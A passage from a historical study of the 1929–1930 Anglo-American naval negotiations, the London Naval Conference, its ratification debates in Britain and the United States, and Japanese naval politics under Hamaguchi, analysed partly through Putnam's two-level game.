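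The next public gesture had more substance. On 11 July MacDonald told Dawes that he had slowed preparations for two cruisers in the 1928 programme, and by 14 July Hoover had offered to slow three American ones. They held the news until 24 July, when MacDonald announced the suspensions in the Commons and Hoover did so in Washington, where he was formally proclaiming the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* records that Hoover, after reading MacDonald's statement, welcomed it "with real satisfaction" and said the two countries would no longer compete as potential enemies. Newspaper readers saw two leaders responding to each other's generosity, and few could have known that they had arranged the exchange beforehand.

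Both men lost some support at home over it. The Admiralty also cancelled a submarine contract, and the shipbuilder Beardmore laid off seven hundred workers on the Clyde, according to Papers Past's *Naval Reduction*. Paul McNutt, the head of the American Legion, a large veterans' organization, complained that the United States could reach parity only if it built more cruisers or Britain scrapped some. Hoover rebuked him publicly. Such complaints probably helped the negotiations, since each leader could see the other taking a step that was unpopular at home.

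### From seventy cruisers to fifty

The two governments agreed on most other matters within weeks. A list Stimson drew up in July, published by the U.S. State Department, includes parity in every class of ship, no change to the Washington ratios, and American scrapping of surplus destroyers and submarines down to the British level. Cruisers were harder to agree on. Counting ships in service, under construction and authorized, Britain had 402,800 tons and the United States about 300,000, though most of the American tonnage was still only planned. Stimson thought Britain would practically have to stop building cruisers until 1936.

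According to Fanning, the Admiralty had reduced its demand from seventy cruisers to sixty soon after Labour's victory. On 29 July MacDonald put the lower figure in a memorandum, dividing it into fifteen heavy cruisers and forty-five light ones, and sent copies to Washington and the Admiralty for comment. Stimson was shocked because Britain had only fifty-two cruisers in service, so the proposal amounted to an increase. MacDonald replied that the true comparison was with the ships Britain would otherwise have to build.

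Gibson urged Washington to be patient, in a letter that Dawes forwarded. He described MacDonald as a novice who had to rely on the Admiralty for figures and had absorbed some of its opinions, but was almost as open to American suggestions. MacDonald and Albert Alexander, the navy minister, had both told Gibson that they ruled out a war between Britain and the United States. They wanted only enough ships to meet Britain's needs against other powers.

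On 8 August MacDonald offered to limit Britain to fifty cruisers. He based the number on how many Britain would have left in 1936 if it replaced none of those that wore out, which was fifteen heavy and thirty-four light, or forty-nine. He could not stop building altogether, because the dockyards needed work and too many ships would otherwise grow old at the same time, so he proposed to scrap and replace an extra cruiser each year. A week later Stimson told Dawes that the two countries had never been so near to complete agreement.

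In return, the admirals were free to ask for more cruisers after 1936. Alexander told the Commons in May 1930 that the Admiralty's advice about fifty cruisers applied only up to that year (Hansard, 1930). They also got more new ships. The Americans had understood that Britain would build seven cruisers before 1936, but on 30 August MacDonald asked for fourteen. Britain would still have thirty-five light cruisers, but more of them would be modern, and the whole cruiser fleet would come to 339,000 tons. Stimson objected strongly, then gave way when MacDonald insisted that he could go no lower.

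William Bridgeman, Baldwin's former navy minister, later demanded to know in the House of Lords on whose authority the minimum had fallen from seventy to fifty. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty* (1930) answered that the senior admirals would not have accepted fifty on purely technical grounds, and had very properly given "the best technical form they could" to the government's disarmament policy. This seems right, since ministers told the Admiralty what kind of world to plan for and it found a number to suit. The election had a large influence on the number, because Labour had campaigned on disarmament, but public pressure during the talks had very little. Voters did not know the figures, and the Wairarapa Age's *Naval Limitation* (1929) reports that British officials told reporters in August that confidentiality was the whole essence of the conversations.

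### Hoover and the General Board

Hoover also had to overcome resistance from his own navy. To match 339,000 British tons, the General Board wanted twenty-one heavy cruisers, the ten modern light cruisers already in service and eight new light ones. On 11 September Hoover summoned its members to the White House, the only time he did so as president, and angrily told them to apply a yardstick to their figures. After allowing for the age and guns of the ships, they kept the twenty-one heavy cruisers but agreed to give up three of the new light ones, which brought the American total down to 315,000 tons.

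MacDonald wanted the Americans to have no more than eighteen heavy cruisers because the Japanese navy was expected to claim 70 percent of the American figure. Under an earlier American plan for twenty-three, that would have given Japan sixteen, one more than Britain. With eighteen American ships, Japan could claim about thirteen, which he thought Australia and the other Dominions might accept.

Stimson had held back the formal announcement of MacDonald's visit until he knew the Board's answer, because he did not want the prime minister to commit publicly to coming and then receive an unfavourable cable about cruisers. Dawes had argued in August that the two leaders should reach an understanding before fixing a date. The British government announced the visit on 12 September. By then the difference had narrowed to three heavy cruisers, or perhaps four light ones in their place.

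### The Shearer affair

By then Hoover had also found a way to embarrass the opponents of naval limits. In August William Shearer, the lobbyist who had supplied anti-British material to reporters at Geneva, sued the Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri companies for $257,655 in unpaid fees. To collect, he had to reveal who had hired him. Time's *Arson* reported his boast that he had spent well over $100,000 to "break up" the conference.

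On 30 August Hoover wrote to Stimson that the Shearer case might serve as a "useful public example", and that they would need one sooner or later. A week later, in *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, Hoover (1929) accused Shearer of stirring international distrust and hatred, asked the companies to explain themselves and directed the attorney general to consider what the government could do. He said that every American had the right to campaign openly for a larger navy, but that firms hoping for naval contracts should not do so secretly. He added that he was making the matter public so that no one could misunderstand his determination to protect the current negotiations.

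Eugene Grace, the president of Bethlehem Steel, admitted that the shipbuilders had jointly paid Shearer $7,500 in December 1926 to promote American merchant shipping, and $25,000 the next spring to attend the Geneva conference. Bethlehem paid a third of each sum. Grace insisted that Shearer had gone to Geneva only to observe, and that he and his chairman, Charles Schwab, had not heard of Shearer until that December. Senator Borah asked whether the shipbuilders were "living in an intellectual cave", according to Time's *Epic Lobby*. Clinton Bardo, who ran American Brown Boveri's shipbuilding subsidiary, told senators that Shearer had received about $46,750, the Evening Post reported. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst also paid Shearer $2,000 a month to campaign for a big navy and against the League of Nations and the World Court.

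Shearer had spent six weeks at Geneva, handing out daily statistics and copies of exercises worked out at the Naval War College. Wythe Williams, who covered the conference for the *New York Times*, recalled that hardly any correspondent felt able to ignore the handouts, and that even British reporters consulted them. Williams wrote that if the shipbuilders had hired Shearer to wreck the conference, people at Geneva would have said he earned his money. But a State Department investigation found that he had little influence on the delegates, and Gibson once remarked that his information was correct. Shearer could sharpen the newspapers' account of the quarrel, but the British demand for seventy cruisers did not originate with him.

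The government had known about Shearer for almost two years. Kellogg learned in December 1927 that Bethlehem had employed him, obtained an apology from the company and let the matter drop. He explained in 1929 that publicity "would have misled the public" into thinking that Shearer's activities had international importance. Hoover did give them that importance, and he was so pleased with the results that he told Vansittart he wished Britain could find a Shearer too.

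Borah called for a Senate inquiry, and hearings began on 20 September. Schwab told the senators that hiring Shearer had been most unwise. Shearer introduced himself as an "American, Christian, Protestant, Nationalist" and produced a supposedly secret British document that turned out to be a satire by an Irish-American doctor. The journalist Drew Pearson testified that at least four American naval experts had often talked with Shearer at Geneva. One of them, Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, denied any connection. The senators adjourned while MacDonald was in the country, then met on and off until January.

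Fanning concludes that the affair did much to turn newspapers and Congress against the shipbuilders and their allies. Some of the damage was undeserved. The National Security League, for which Shearer had made radio broadcasts, lost members after an investigation directed by the White House, although neither the investigator nor the FBI found strong ties between Shearer and the League's founder. The scandal was less useful against serving officers. Hoover denied that Admiral Hilary Jones, a naval expert in the American delegation at Geneva, had worked with Shearer. Five days after the president's statement, the General Board still insisted on twenty-one heavy cruisers, and Hoover had to argue with the admirals in person.

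### MacDonald in America

MacDonald sailed on 28 September after a noisy send-off. The crowd at Waterloo station was so thick that the war minister lost his watch, according to Papers Past's *Move Towards World Peace*. Baldwin had called on MacDonald the day before to wish him success, which made it awkward for Conservatives to attack the trip. MacDonald told the press that he expected no "spectacular developments" in Washington, because the naval talks had gone as far as two governments could take them. He hoped instead "to narrow the Atlantic". He assured the Labour Party conference that Britain and the United States would not present other nations with a finished agreement.

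On 4 October, the day MacDonald reached New York, Hoover briefed reporters on condition that they did not quote him. He told them that much of the visit's success depended on whether they stayed as friendly as they had been (Hoover, 1929, *The President's News Conference*). He listed subjects they should not speculate about, including alliances, war debts and the League of Nations. He also said that he and MacDonald would not discuss cruiser tonnage.

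MacDonald and Hoover discussed cruiser numbers that weekend at Hoover's camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia. Hoover hinted that he might accept eighteen heavy cruisers, MacDonald's number, and seventeen light ones. He thought those numbers would be hard to reach while Britain insisted on 339,000 tons and fourteen new ships, and he wanted the figures kept secret until the conference. He may have meant on Friday only that there would be no formal bargaining, but he gave reporters the wrong idea of what the two men would discuss.

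On 7 October MacDonald addressed the Senate, which interrupted a tariff debate to hear him. "We are not out for any exclusive alliance," he said, answering the suspicion Dawes had warned him about in June. *The Times* of London singled out Borah as his most enthusiastic listener. Borah chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Hoover could hardly get a treaty through the Senate without him. However, Papers Past's *Naval Limitations* reports that Borah had said in August that parity meant a great deal if it came with reductions and very little if it came only with limits. MacDonald's speech contained no figures, but the United States had only ten modern cruisers, so parity at anything like the British level would require it to build many more.

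Four days later MacDonald spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, in a broadcast that reached Britain and the Empire as well as the United States. He reminded his friendly American audience that he too had voters to satisfy, describing the affection the British felt for their ships and how hard it would be to make them feel secure if they accepted any limit on the navy.

*Joint Statement Following Meetings With British Prime Minister MacDonald* (Hoover and MacDonald, 1929), issued on 9 October, contained just as few figures. In it the two leaders started from the Kellogg–Briand Pact, called war between their countries unthinkable and announced that they had agreed to parity "category by category". They hoped that the British and American peoples would welcome their efforts to secure peace by means "rooted in public opinion". Both governments had accepted parity by July, but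 the public heard about the principle in October and had no chance to judge the number of ships.

### Each leader's interest in the other's popularity

Putnam argues that a negotiator should want his counterpart to be popular at home, because popularity enlarges the counterpart's win-set. A larger win-set makes a deal more likely and gives the negotiator more leverage. By this logic, MacDonald and Hoover each had two reasons to help the other look like a successful peacemaker.

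The visit made agreement easier to defend in both countries. When MacDonald reported to the Commons on 5 November, Baldwin and the Liberal leader, David Lloyd George, both congratulated him. Their approval mattered because his opponents could outvote him. The visit also pleased his own party, including Hugh Dalton, a junior minister who did not normally admire him. Hall thinks the visit and the Shearer hearings together left supporters of a big navy in the United States weaker than at any time since the war.

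There is less evidence that public support gave the two leaders leverage. MacDonald made his largest concession, the cut to fifty cruisers, seven weeks before he sailed, so his American reception cannot explain it. The only important change during the visit was Hoover's hint about eighteen heavy cruisers. This fits Putnam's argument, since a president with public support could more safely disappoint the General Board. But MacDonald reported that Hoover already seemed as anxious as the British to reach that figure, and Hoover made no firm offer.

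Popularity abroad also did less for MacDonald than popularity at home, because American crowds could not approve a British concession. At the Rapidan, Hoover proposed that navies should let food ships pass freely in wartime. MacDonald was sympathetic and cabled London for advice. The Cabinet secretary, Maurice Hankey, thought the Americans had waited to raise the subject until MacDonald was "drunk with success". The Cabinet and the Chiefs of Staff objected because blockade was one of Britain's main weapons, and MacDonald persuaded Hoover to leave the proposal out of the joint statement.

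Both leaders were mobilizing opinion, at least about the naval agreement. They had settled most of the terms before the tour, and Fanning finds that American peace groups had little to do with the proposals of late 1929. Hoover's handling of Shearer and his briefing of reporters show how hard he worked to prepare the public. In November The Spectator (1929) reported a speech about the principles the two men had agreed on. According to the speech, statesmen would overrule experts, and people everywhere had to understand the issue, but nobody could put it to them simply until the governments had adjusted the technical details. The editors wrote that they had never read "such a daring manifesto" for making popular opinion the judge, although the public would judge the agreement only after the governments had reached it.

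McKercher's findings limit how much the campaign can explain. If relations had been improving since the winter, MacDonald's reception was partly a result of that improvement. It is easier to support the more modest claim that the tour made it politically harder for senators and Conservatives to reopen the quarrel.

### Terms settled and terms left open

| Issue | Privately, by 12 September | After the visit |
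|---|---|---|
| Parity between Britain and the United States | Accepted in every class of ship | Announced on 9 October |
| British cruisers | 50 ships until 1936, about 339,000 tons | Hoover still wanted less tonnage and fewer new ships |
| American heavy cruisers | 21 or 18 | Hoover hinted at 18, without a firm agreement |
| Destroyers | United States to scrap down to the British level | Both leaders hoped for a limit of 150,000 tons |
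| Battleships | Washington ratios unchanged | No agreement on the size or timing of new ships |
| Neutral shipping in wartime | Postponed | Postponed again |
| Japanese, French and Italian fleets | Left for a conference | Left for a conference |

The British government sent invitations to a five-power conference on 7 October, the day MacDonald spoke to the Senate, and France, Italy and Japan had accepted by 16 October. The three governments had received regular reports on the summer's talks but taken little part in them. Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength in cruisers, and Italy wanted equality with France. French officials were the most suspicious of the new friendship between London and Washington. They remembered the conference of 1921 and expected the British and American governments, supported by their newspapers, to press France to accept figures the two had already chosen.

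## The London conference and its ratification, 1930

Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald had spent the autumn of 1929 presenting themselves as peacemakers. In January 1930 they had to produce a treaty with three other governments, and many voters expected smaller navies. French officials noticed that this pressure weakened the two leaders' negotiating position. A foreign ministry official wrote to the prime minister, André Tardieu, that MacDonald had staked much on the conference, Hoover rather less, and French leaders little. According to Fanning, the official added that "politically we do not need success at any price".

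### A public opening and closed sessions

King George V opened the conference on 21 January in the Royal Gallery of the House of Lords, with about four hundred journalists present. Twenty-one British transmitters carried his speech. *The Greatest Broadcast of History* (1930), a press report, claimed the largest radio audience ever, though nobody could have measured it. According to The Spectator's *Broadcasting the King's Speech at the Naval Conference* (1930), reception was excellent as far away as Iceland and Latvia. Fog prevented Pathe Super Gazette from recording the opening, so its newsreel *Towards World Peace* (1930) instead showed the leading delegates and a warning from MacDonald that there would be difficulties.

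Two days later the delegates agreed to work in closed committees and to hold full sessions only when they had major decisions to announce. Charles Evans Hughes had also bargained mostly in private at Washington in 1921, but only after giving reporters a list of ships to write about. Hall thinks the closed sessions risked alienating the American press, as in 1927, and making Congress more suspicious.

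Hoover had tried to prepare the Senate by sending two of its members, the Republican David Reed of Pennsylvania and the Democrat Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, in a delegation led by his secretary of state, Henry Stimson. At a news conference on 7 January, Hoover promised the delegates complete support "in any conclusions which they may come to". He withdrew that support in March, when Stimson considered a promise to consult with France.

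The British and Americans soon settled their autumn dispute over the last few cruisers. By 5 February the American delegates had accepted eighteen heavy cruisers instead of the twenty-one their navy's General Board wanted. Admiral William Pratt, their chief technical adviser, supported the plan, but Admiral Hilary Jones opposed it so strongly that he dissociated himself from it. Jones then fell ill and went home.

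### The women's deputation

On 6 February MacDonald, Stimson and the chief Japanese delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, received a deputation of women at St James's Palace. The women came from the United States, Britain, France and Japan, but not from Italy, the fifth power at the conference. The British organizers, the Women's Peace Crusade, published a record of the meeting as *Women and Disarmament* (1930).

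The American speaker, Mrs Edgerton Parsons, said that her eleven organizations had six million members, a quarter of the women's vote in the United States. The British petitioners claimed more than two million. Madame Rudler brought an address from eleven French societies and pointed out that the conference had so far heard only from French men, since French women could not vote. Two Japanese delegates, Tsune Gauntlett and Miss Hayashi, brought a basket of 180,000 signatures, which was too heavy for them to lift onto the table. Dominion's *Women's Peace Crusade* (1930) reported that Japanese campaigners had collected the signatures in twenty days. The idea of a joint deputation had come from Japan.

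The totals probably overstated the support. Only the Japanese brought individual signatures; in the other organizations, officers signed for their members. The British figure may include some women twice, because the Crusade included both the National Council of Women and the Young Women's Christian Association, which was affiliated to the Council. But these were not fringe groups. Beaumont (2020), in *Women's Organisations, Active Citizenship, and the Peace Movement*, describes both as fairly conservative bodies that were concerned mainly with women's welfare and wanted to prevent war through diplomacy, but were not strictly pacifist.

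All four groups asked for large cuts. Lady Horsley, who spoke for the British women, urged the delegates not to accept a compromise that limited navies without reducing them. Margery Corbett Ashby, the president of an international suffrage organization, warned that failure would affect elections, because voters would choose governments that could reduce armaments. Parsons made her organizations' support depend on the results, saying they were willing to mobilize public opinion "in so far as they are able to applaud your success".

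MacDonald thanked the women warmly but promised very little. He said the London conference would not be the last, and asked them to keep working so that the next one could satisfy them more. He also asked them to consider the five delegations' different needs, and to count cancelled building plans as well as scrapped ships when they judged the agreement, since "To reduce programmes now is just as effective as to reduce navies".

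He had a point about programmes, because rival navies reacted to planned ships as well as existing ones. But a government can easily cancel ships it was never likely to build. The argument was also convenient for MacDonald, since he and Hoover had agreed on a level of parity that required the United States to build more cruisers. Stimson also urged patience, saying that it had taken at least a century to abolish trial by battle within a single community. Corbett Ashby replied that they now lived in the age of the aeroplane, not the bullock cart.

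Journalists were in the room, and the government's wireless service sent a report of MacDonald's reply abroad the same day, as the New Zealand newspaper story *Women and Peace* shows. MacDonald was using the meeting to prepare a much larger audience for a small reduction, though the people he was meeting wanted a big one.

### Private views of the campaigners

MacDonald was cheerful in public, but his diary records some of his worries. According to *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932*, he was depressed about unemployment on Christmas Eve 1929 and hoped that naval savings would help, provided that Britain's security did not suffer. Other entries from that winter show that he was determined to handle naval talks with the United States himself. By 12 February, six days after he met the women, the quarrel between France and Italy had greatly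 annoyed and distressed him. These entries help explain his caution about cuts, but they do not show what he thought of the peace campaigners.

American officials left clearer evidence. Dorothy Detzer, the Washington lobbyist of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wrote to Hoover daily to protest the American position on parity. A State Department official complained to her that answering the letters she prompted took the whole stenographic pool. Joseph Cotton, who ran the department while Stimson was in London, told peace groups that he deplored "this business of shooting at the piano player".

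Hoover's views were closer to the campaigners' than these complaints suggest. In September 1929 he had written in a letter meant for MacDonald that it was illogical to build ships at fabulous expense in the hope of sinking many of them six years later. He had also promised reduction in an Armistice Day speech, and peace groups reminded him of it. But he thought most Americans expected parity with Britain, and the United States could have both parity and a smaller cruiser fleet only if the British made much deeper cuts.

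### The French demand

The French delegation arrived with a programme that would give France 725,000 tons of warships by 1936. It also refused equality with Italy and wanted to stay at least 240,000 tons ahead. The Italian delegates said they would accept any total, however low, as long as France's was no higher.

This threatened the agreement between Britain and the United States. The Admiralty wanted a fleet as large as the French and Italian fleets combined, so if France built an extra ton and Italy matched it, Britain would want two more. The United States would then have to build more to keep parity, and Japan would expect an increase as well.

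French delegates said they could lower their figures if other governments made France safer. They mainly wanted a mutual assistance treaty committing Britain to help if another country attacked France, particularly in the Mediterranean. They also showed interest in a consultative pact, a much weaker promise to confer in a crisis, like the one in the Four-Power Treaty of 1921 for the Pacific. The Kellogg–Briand Pact had no provision for responding to a signatory that broke it by starting a war.

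The French and Italian governments both cited opposition at home. Aristide Briand, now the French foreign minister, said that if he offered lower figures before Italy produced its own, parliament would throw the government out within forty-eight hours. The Italian foreign minister, Dino Grandi, claimed that if he accepted the French terms he would be shot at the first station across the border. Briand's claim was more believable, because parliament had already brought down Tardieu's government in February, over other matters. Grandi served Benito Mussolini's dictatorship, which had no parliament able to bring it down and controlled the press that attacked France.

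### A promise to consult

American peace campaigners took up the idea of consultation. The historian James Shotwell complained in a letter to the *New York Times* that the delegates had examined almost every bolt on their ships but neglected consultation. In February Shotwell, Detzer, Carrie Chapman Catt, the journalist Walter Lippmann and others met in New York to sign a petition that eventually gathered twelve hundred signatures. It asked the delegates to make the Kellogg–Briand Pact the basis of the talks, to reduce arms, and to drop an American request for a new battleship.

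Senator Robinson had told American reporters in London that the peace movement was a small band of pacifists outside the mainstream. The petition was partly a reply to him, though the signatures of twelve hundred prominent people do not disprove his claim. But the campaigners could reach many people. Frederick Libby, whose National Council for Prevention of War wanted to abolish battleships, sent a pamphlet on the conference to 2,400 daily newspapers, as well as to libraries, church journals and every state governor.

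Stimson was sympathetic to consultation for a time. In early March he told the French that his government could not join a pact that simply guaranteed French power in Europe, but suggested that it might agree to an addition to the Kellogg–Briand Pact. Hoover rejected this as well. He feared that Americans would mistake an agreement to consult for a commitment to fight, and that the Senate would then defeat the whole treaty. He told a British diplomat that the American public would rather spend $500 million to match a larger British fleet than let American policy depend on France.

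Hoover had no way to test this claim about public opinion, but his concern about the Senate was reasonable. Senators had only narrowly approved the Four-Power Treaty in 1922, and a similar promise about Europe would probably have met stronger opposition. In Putnam's terms, Hoover was trying to avoid involuntary defection.

MacDonald had the same problem with a much larger request. According to *Naval Conference*, a press report of the time, he told the Commons that Britain would accept no obligations beyond the League of Nations Covenant and the 1925 Locarno treaty, in which it had guaranteed the Franco-German border. His foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, was more willing to accept a pact with France. But MacDonald led a minority government, which lost a vote in the Commons on 11 March, and he believed that most British people would see consultation as an alliance. Any action against an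 aggressor would also fall mainly on the British navy, which would have to enforce a blockade.

Briand left for Paris on 21 March. MacDonald telephoned Stimson at midnight in great agitation, and they met with Henderson to look for a way to save the five-power treaty. Without asking Washington, Stimson agreed to a limited promise of consultation if Britain gave France a guarantee. Hoover overruled him and announced that the United States would not accept a consultative pact.

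### Quieting the peace groups

The Foreign Policy Association, which favoured a larger American role in the world, planned a protest meeting in New York. Hoover sent its head, James McDonald, a message saying that seven eminent Americans were doing their best in London and that people should "let them alone". Before breakfast on 25 March, Hoover telephoned Thomas Lamont, a partner in the bank J.P. Morgan, and asked him to stop the association from campaigning for the pact. Lamont persuaded McDonald and his colleagues to wait. He assured the White House that they would not act without consulting it, and arranged for two of them to go to Washington for talks.

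In London, Stimson complained of "peace propaganda" in support of the French position, and restricted the delegation's press room to journalists who sent daily reports home. This excluded representatives of the Foreign Policy Association, Libby's council and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had been using the room to promote their cause. Hoover, who had attacked shipbuilders in 1929 for secretly employing a lobbyist against naval limits, was now using the private influence of a banker, Lamont, to quiet supporters of disarmament. Lamont had no contract to win, unlike the shipbuilders, but the public did not know about his role either.

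Fanning thinks the peace groups came closest to affecting policy on the consultative pact, because American leaders disagreed about it. Once those leaders united against the pact, the groups gave way, partly because they did not want to appear disloyal. Hoover thought the pact promised too much. But even if he had agreed with the groups, they probably would not have saved the five-power treaty, since the French had said that consultation alone was not enough.

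The British made a last attempt in April, offering to clarify their duty under the League Covenant to act against an aggressor. The Cabinet insisted that Parliament would still have to approve any action, so the French would have gained no certainty, and they rejected the offer. On 10 April the heads of the delegations agreed that only Britain, the United States and Japan would accept the main limits.

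### The London treaty

All five governments signed the treaty on 22 April, but the French and Italian delegates signed only its general parts. In those parts, all five agreed to build no new capital ships until the end of 1936, to limit most submarines to 2,000 tons each, and to exchange information about new warships. They also agreed that submarines must follow the same law as surface warships when attacking merchant vessels. The British had again asked for the abolition of submarines, this time with American support, but France and Japan refused.

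The other three governments went further. Britain would cut its capital ships from twenty to fifteen, the United States from eighteen to fifteen, and Japan from ten to nine. Britain could have fifteen heavy cruisers, the United States eighteen and Japan twelve, and each could keep 52,700 tons of submarines. The treaty also limited light cruisers and destroyers.

An "escalator clause" let any of the three exceed its limits if it thought new construction by another country endangered its safety. The British needed this protection against France and Italy, and without it they might not have signed any limit on cruisers. But a large French programme could therefore undo limits France had never accepted. France kept more than 80,000 tons of submarines, well above the limit for each of the three. British diplomats kept trying to reconcile the French and Italian governments and announced complete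 agreement in March 1931, but the agreement collapsed within weeks.

The United States gave up the new battleship that the New York petitioners had opposed. The petitioners deserved little credit, because the British also objected to the ship, and Hoover and Stimson decided that an agreement mattered more. The women who visited St James's Palace had asked for a material reduction. They got one in battleships, but the American cruiser fleet would grow.

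### Ratification in Britain

The British public paid little attention to the treaty. Newspapers were more interested in the budget, talks with Egypt and the mass protests in India. Opposition came mainly from former ministers and admirals, many of whom sat in the House of Lords, where debate began on 8 May.

Lord Carson, who had headed the Admiralty during the war, objected to being "dictated to by America" about what Britain needed for its safety. William Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation at Geneva in 1927, demanded the negotiating papers, and Admirals Beatty and Jellicoe supported him. Lord Cecil, Bridgeman's fellow delegate at Geneva, also opposed the treaty, but because he thought it did too little.

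Winston Churchill led the attack on the treaty in the Commons on 15 May. He argued that it formally accepted Britain's inferiority at sea, because Britain's few cruisers would have to cover much of the world. To show that the Washington agreement had been different, he quoted a 1921 telegram in which David Lloyd George told the British delegation to accept no restriction on ships below 10,000 tons. The telegram was a secret Cabinet paper, and the row over his use of it distracted the House from his argument. Lloyd George himself strongly defended the new treaty.

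MacDonald answered that governments at a conference get only what they can persuade the others to accept, not what they propose. A more serious argument was that Britain could ignore American shipbuilding because it did not expect to fight the United States. According to *Peace of the World*, a newspaper account of his defence, he replied that other countries would still respond to American building, and Britain would then have to respond to them. On that reasoning, an agreement with the United States also limited the threat from other navies.

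Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, was in an awkward position to oppose the treaty because his own government had sought one in 1927. On 2 June he asked for a select committee to examine it, which would have delayed the treaty without openly rejecting it. The Commons voted this down. When Beatty renewed his attack in the Lords in July, the Admiralty had already argued in a brief for ministers that every effective criticism would also have applied to the treaty the Conservatives would have settled for at Geneva. This was a good answer to Baldwin's party, but not to Beatty, who had also opposed compromise in 1927. The treaty passed the Commons without a formal vote on 24 July, and the King approved the necessary legislation on 1 August.

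### The American campaign for the treaty

Hoover began his campaign before anyone had signed the treaty. On 11 April, Cotton asked Stimson to give the news from London "a clear note of exultation" and to get messages from the delegates, especially the senators, saying they were proud of the result. He did not want reporters to form their own conclusions first. Stimson, Reed and Robinson all made radio broadcasts, and the State Department planned to ask well-known figures such as General John Pershing and the aviator Charles Lindbergh for support.

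Hoover said the treaty would save a billion dollars over six years. He reached this figure by comparing the cost of the ships it allowed with the cost of reaching parity at the much higher levels discussed at Geneva in 1927. Congress had not agreed to pay for a fleet of that size, so much of the saving was hypothetical. Admiral Jones, who used a different fleet for comparison, had told the delegates that their plan would increase the navy's costs by adding light cruisers the navy did not want.

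Cotton thought in mid-April that the treaty would barely get the two-thirds majority it needed. Reed advised waiting until the autumn to give Hoover time to win over nervous senators in private, but the president submitted it on 1 May. Senator Borah helped the administration plan its case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the treaty, while the Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's organization, opposed it. Much of the press had been hostile to the conference, but in the end only William Randolph Hearst's newspapers and the *Chicago Tribune* remained firmly against the treaty. Hall thinks the publicity campaign probably caused this change.

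### Hearings and withheld documents

At hearings that began on 12 May, Stimson had to explain why an agreement that allowed more American cruisers should count as disarmament. He argued that an agreed limit ended competition, which created confidence and made later reductions possible. In a radio address on 12 June, he said that "warriors" could not see the political half of the question. Senator Hiram Johnson of California, the treaty's leading Republican opponent, privately called the idea that it was a step towards peace "veriest twaddle".

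Johnson called naval officers to testify who he knew would oppose the treaty, but Stimson also had the support of some senior officers. Pratt and Captain Harry Yarnell argued that a light cruiser with six-inch guns could be as useful as a heavy one. Admiral Mark Bristol, the head of the General Board, called Yarnell's conclusions "valueless". Admiral Frank Schofield, who opposed the treaty, estimated that seven or eight out of ten ranking officers disagreed with Pratt. Even so, the split made it harder for senators to claim that the treaty ignored all professional advice. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty with only four votes against.

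Opponents then demanded the letters and cables from the negotiations. Hoover refused to release the full record because he thought publishing confidential messages would break faith with other governments, but he invited senators to read the documents privately. The demand was partly a delaying tactic and partly a predictable result of how Hoover and MacDonald had negotiated. They had told the public about parity in 1929 but kept the cruiser figures secret, so senators could fairly ask whether they had withheld anything else.

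The Senate finished its regular session on 3 July without voting on the treaty, and Hoover called a special session the same day to consider only that. In his message, he said the choice was between limits and a disastrous naval race, not between a few cruisers of one type or another. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee won passage of a resolution asking for the documents. Robinson helped add a clause that let the president withhold them if disclosure would harm the public interest, and the dispute faded.

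McKellar and Johnson together proposed nine reservations that would have removed most of the treaty's effect, and the Senate rejected them all. It accepted only one reservation, from George Norris of Nebraska, which stated that the treaty involved no secret agreements. On 21 July senators approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9 after seventy hours of floor debate, compared with eight hours for the Washington naval treaty.

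A week before the vote, the *New York Times* printed the objections of British and American opponents side by side. Each group was sure the treaty would leave its own navy permanently inferior.

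## Hamaguchi and the Japanese navy, 1929–1930

Many Japanese officers were as certain as their British and American counterparts that the London treaty would leave their own navy too weak, and they had better means of stopping it. Admirals in Britain and the United States had to persuade legislators, but the heads of Japan's armed services could take their case directly to the emperor.

Hamaguchi Osachi became prime minister in July 1929 as leader of the Minseito, one of the two main parties. He promised to cut public spending, reduce the military and return to the gold standard. His foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, wanted to cooperate with Britain and the United States. A naval agreement would help with all of these aims.

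### Who had to consent

The cabinet conducted negotiations and prepared the budget. One of its members, the navy minister, headed the Navy Ministry, which ran the service and its finances. The Naval General Staff, a separate body, drew up war plans and worked out how many ships those plans required. After the government signed a treaty, the Privy Council, a group of appointed advisers, by custom advised the emperor on whether to ratify it. Emperor Hirohito gave the final consent, but he usually followed the advice he received, so the right to advise him carried great influence.

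Japan's constitution of 1889 did not specify whether the ministers or the staff chiefs should advise the emperor on the size of the fleet. One article gave him supreme command of the army and navy, and the next gave him the power to decide their peacetime strength. The staff chiefs advised him on operations and the ministers on most other matters. Fanning points out that there was also no fixed procedure for ratifying treaties.

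Senior officers also disagreed about who should decide the number of ships. According to Asada Sadao's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Vice-Minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin held that the ministry and the staff had to agree on the number after taking a broad view. Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi, who headed the ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau, went further and thought the government should decide, because ships cost money. The leaders of the staff believed they had a duty to insist on what their war plans needed. Yamanashi and Hori had made their careers mainly in administration, while the chief of the staff, Admiral Kato Kanji, and his deputy, Suetsugu Nobumasa, had served mostly at sea and on the staff.

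### The campaign for 70 percent

Japanese officers had wanted a navy 70 percent as strong as the American one since long before the Washington conference. Nish, in a review of Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, dates the demand to the defence plan of 1907. Even officers who favoured naval limits shared this demand. In September 1928 a navy committee under Vice Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo concluded that the Washington treaty was on the whole good for Japan, which could not hope to win an all-out contest with much richer countries. It also thought war with the United States unlikely. Yet both the committee and the officers who dissented from its report considered 70 percent indispensable in auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines).

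In June 1929, just before Hamaguchi came to power, the previous cabinet approved three demands: total auxiliary tonnage equal to 70 percent of America's, the same ratio in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Heavy cruisers mattered so much because Japanese planners intended to use them, along with submarines, to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the main battle.

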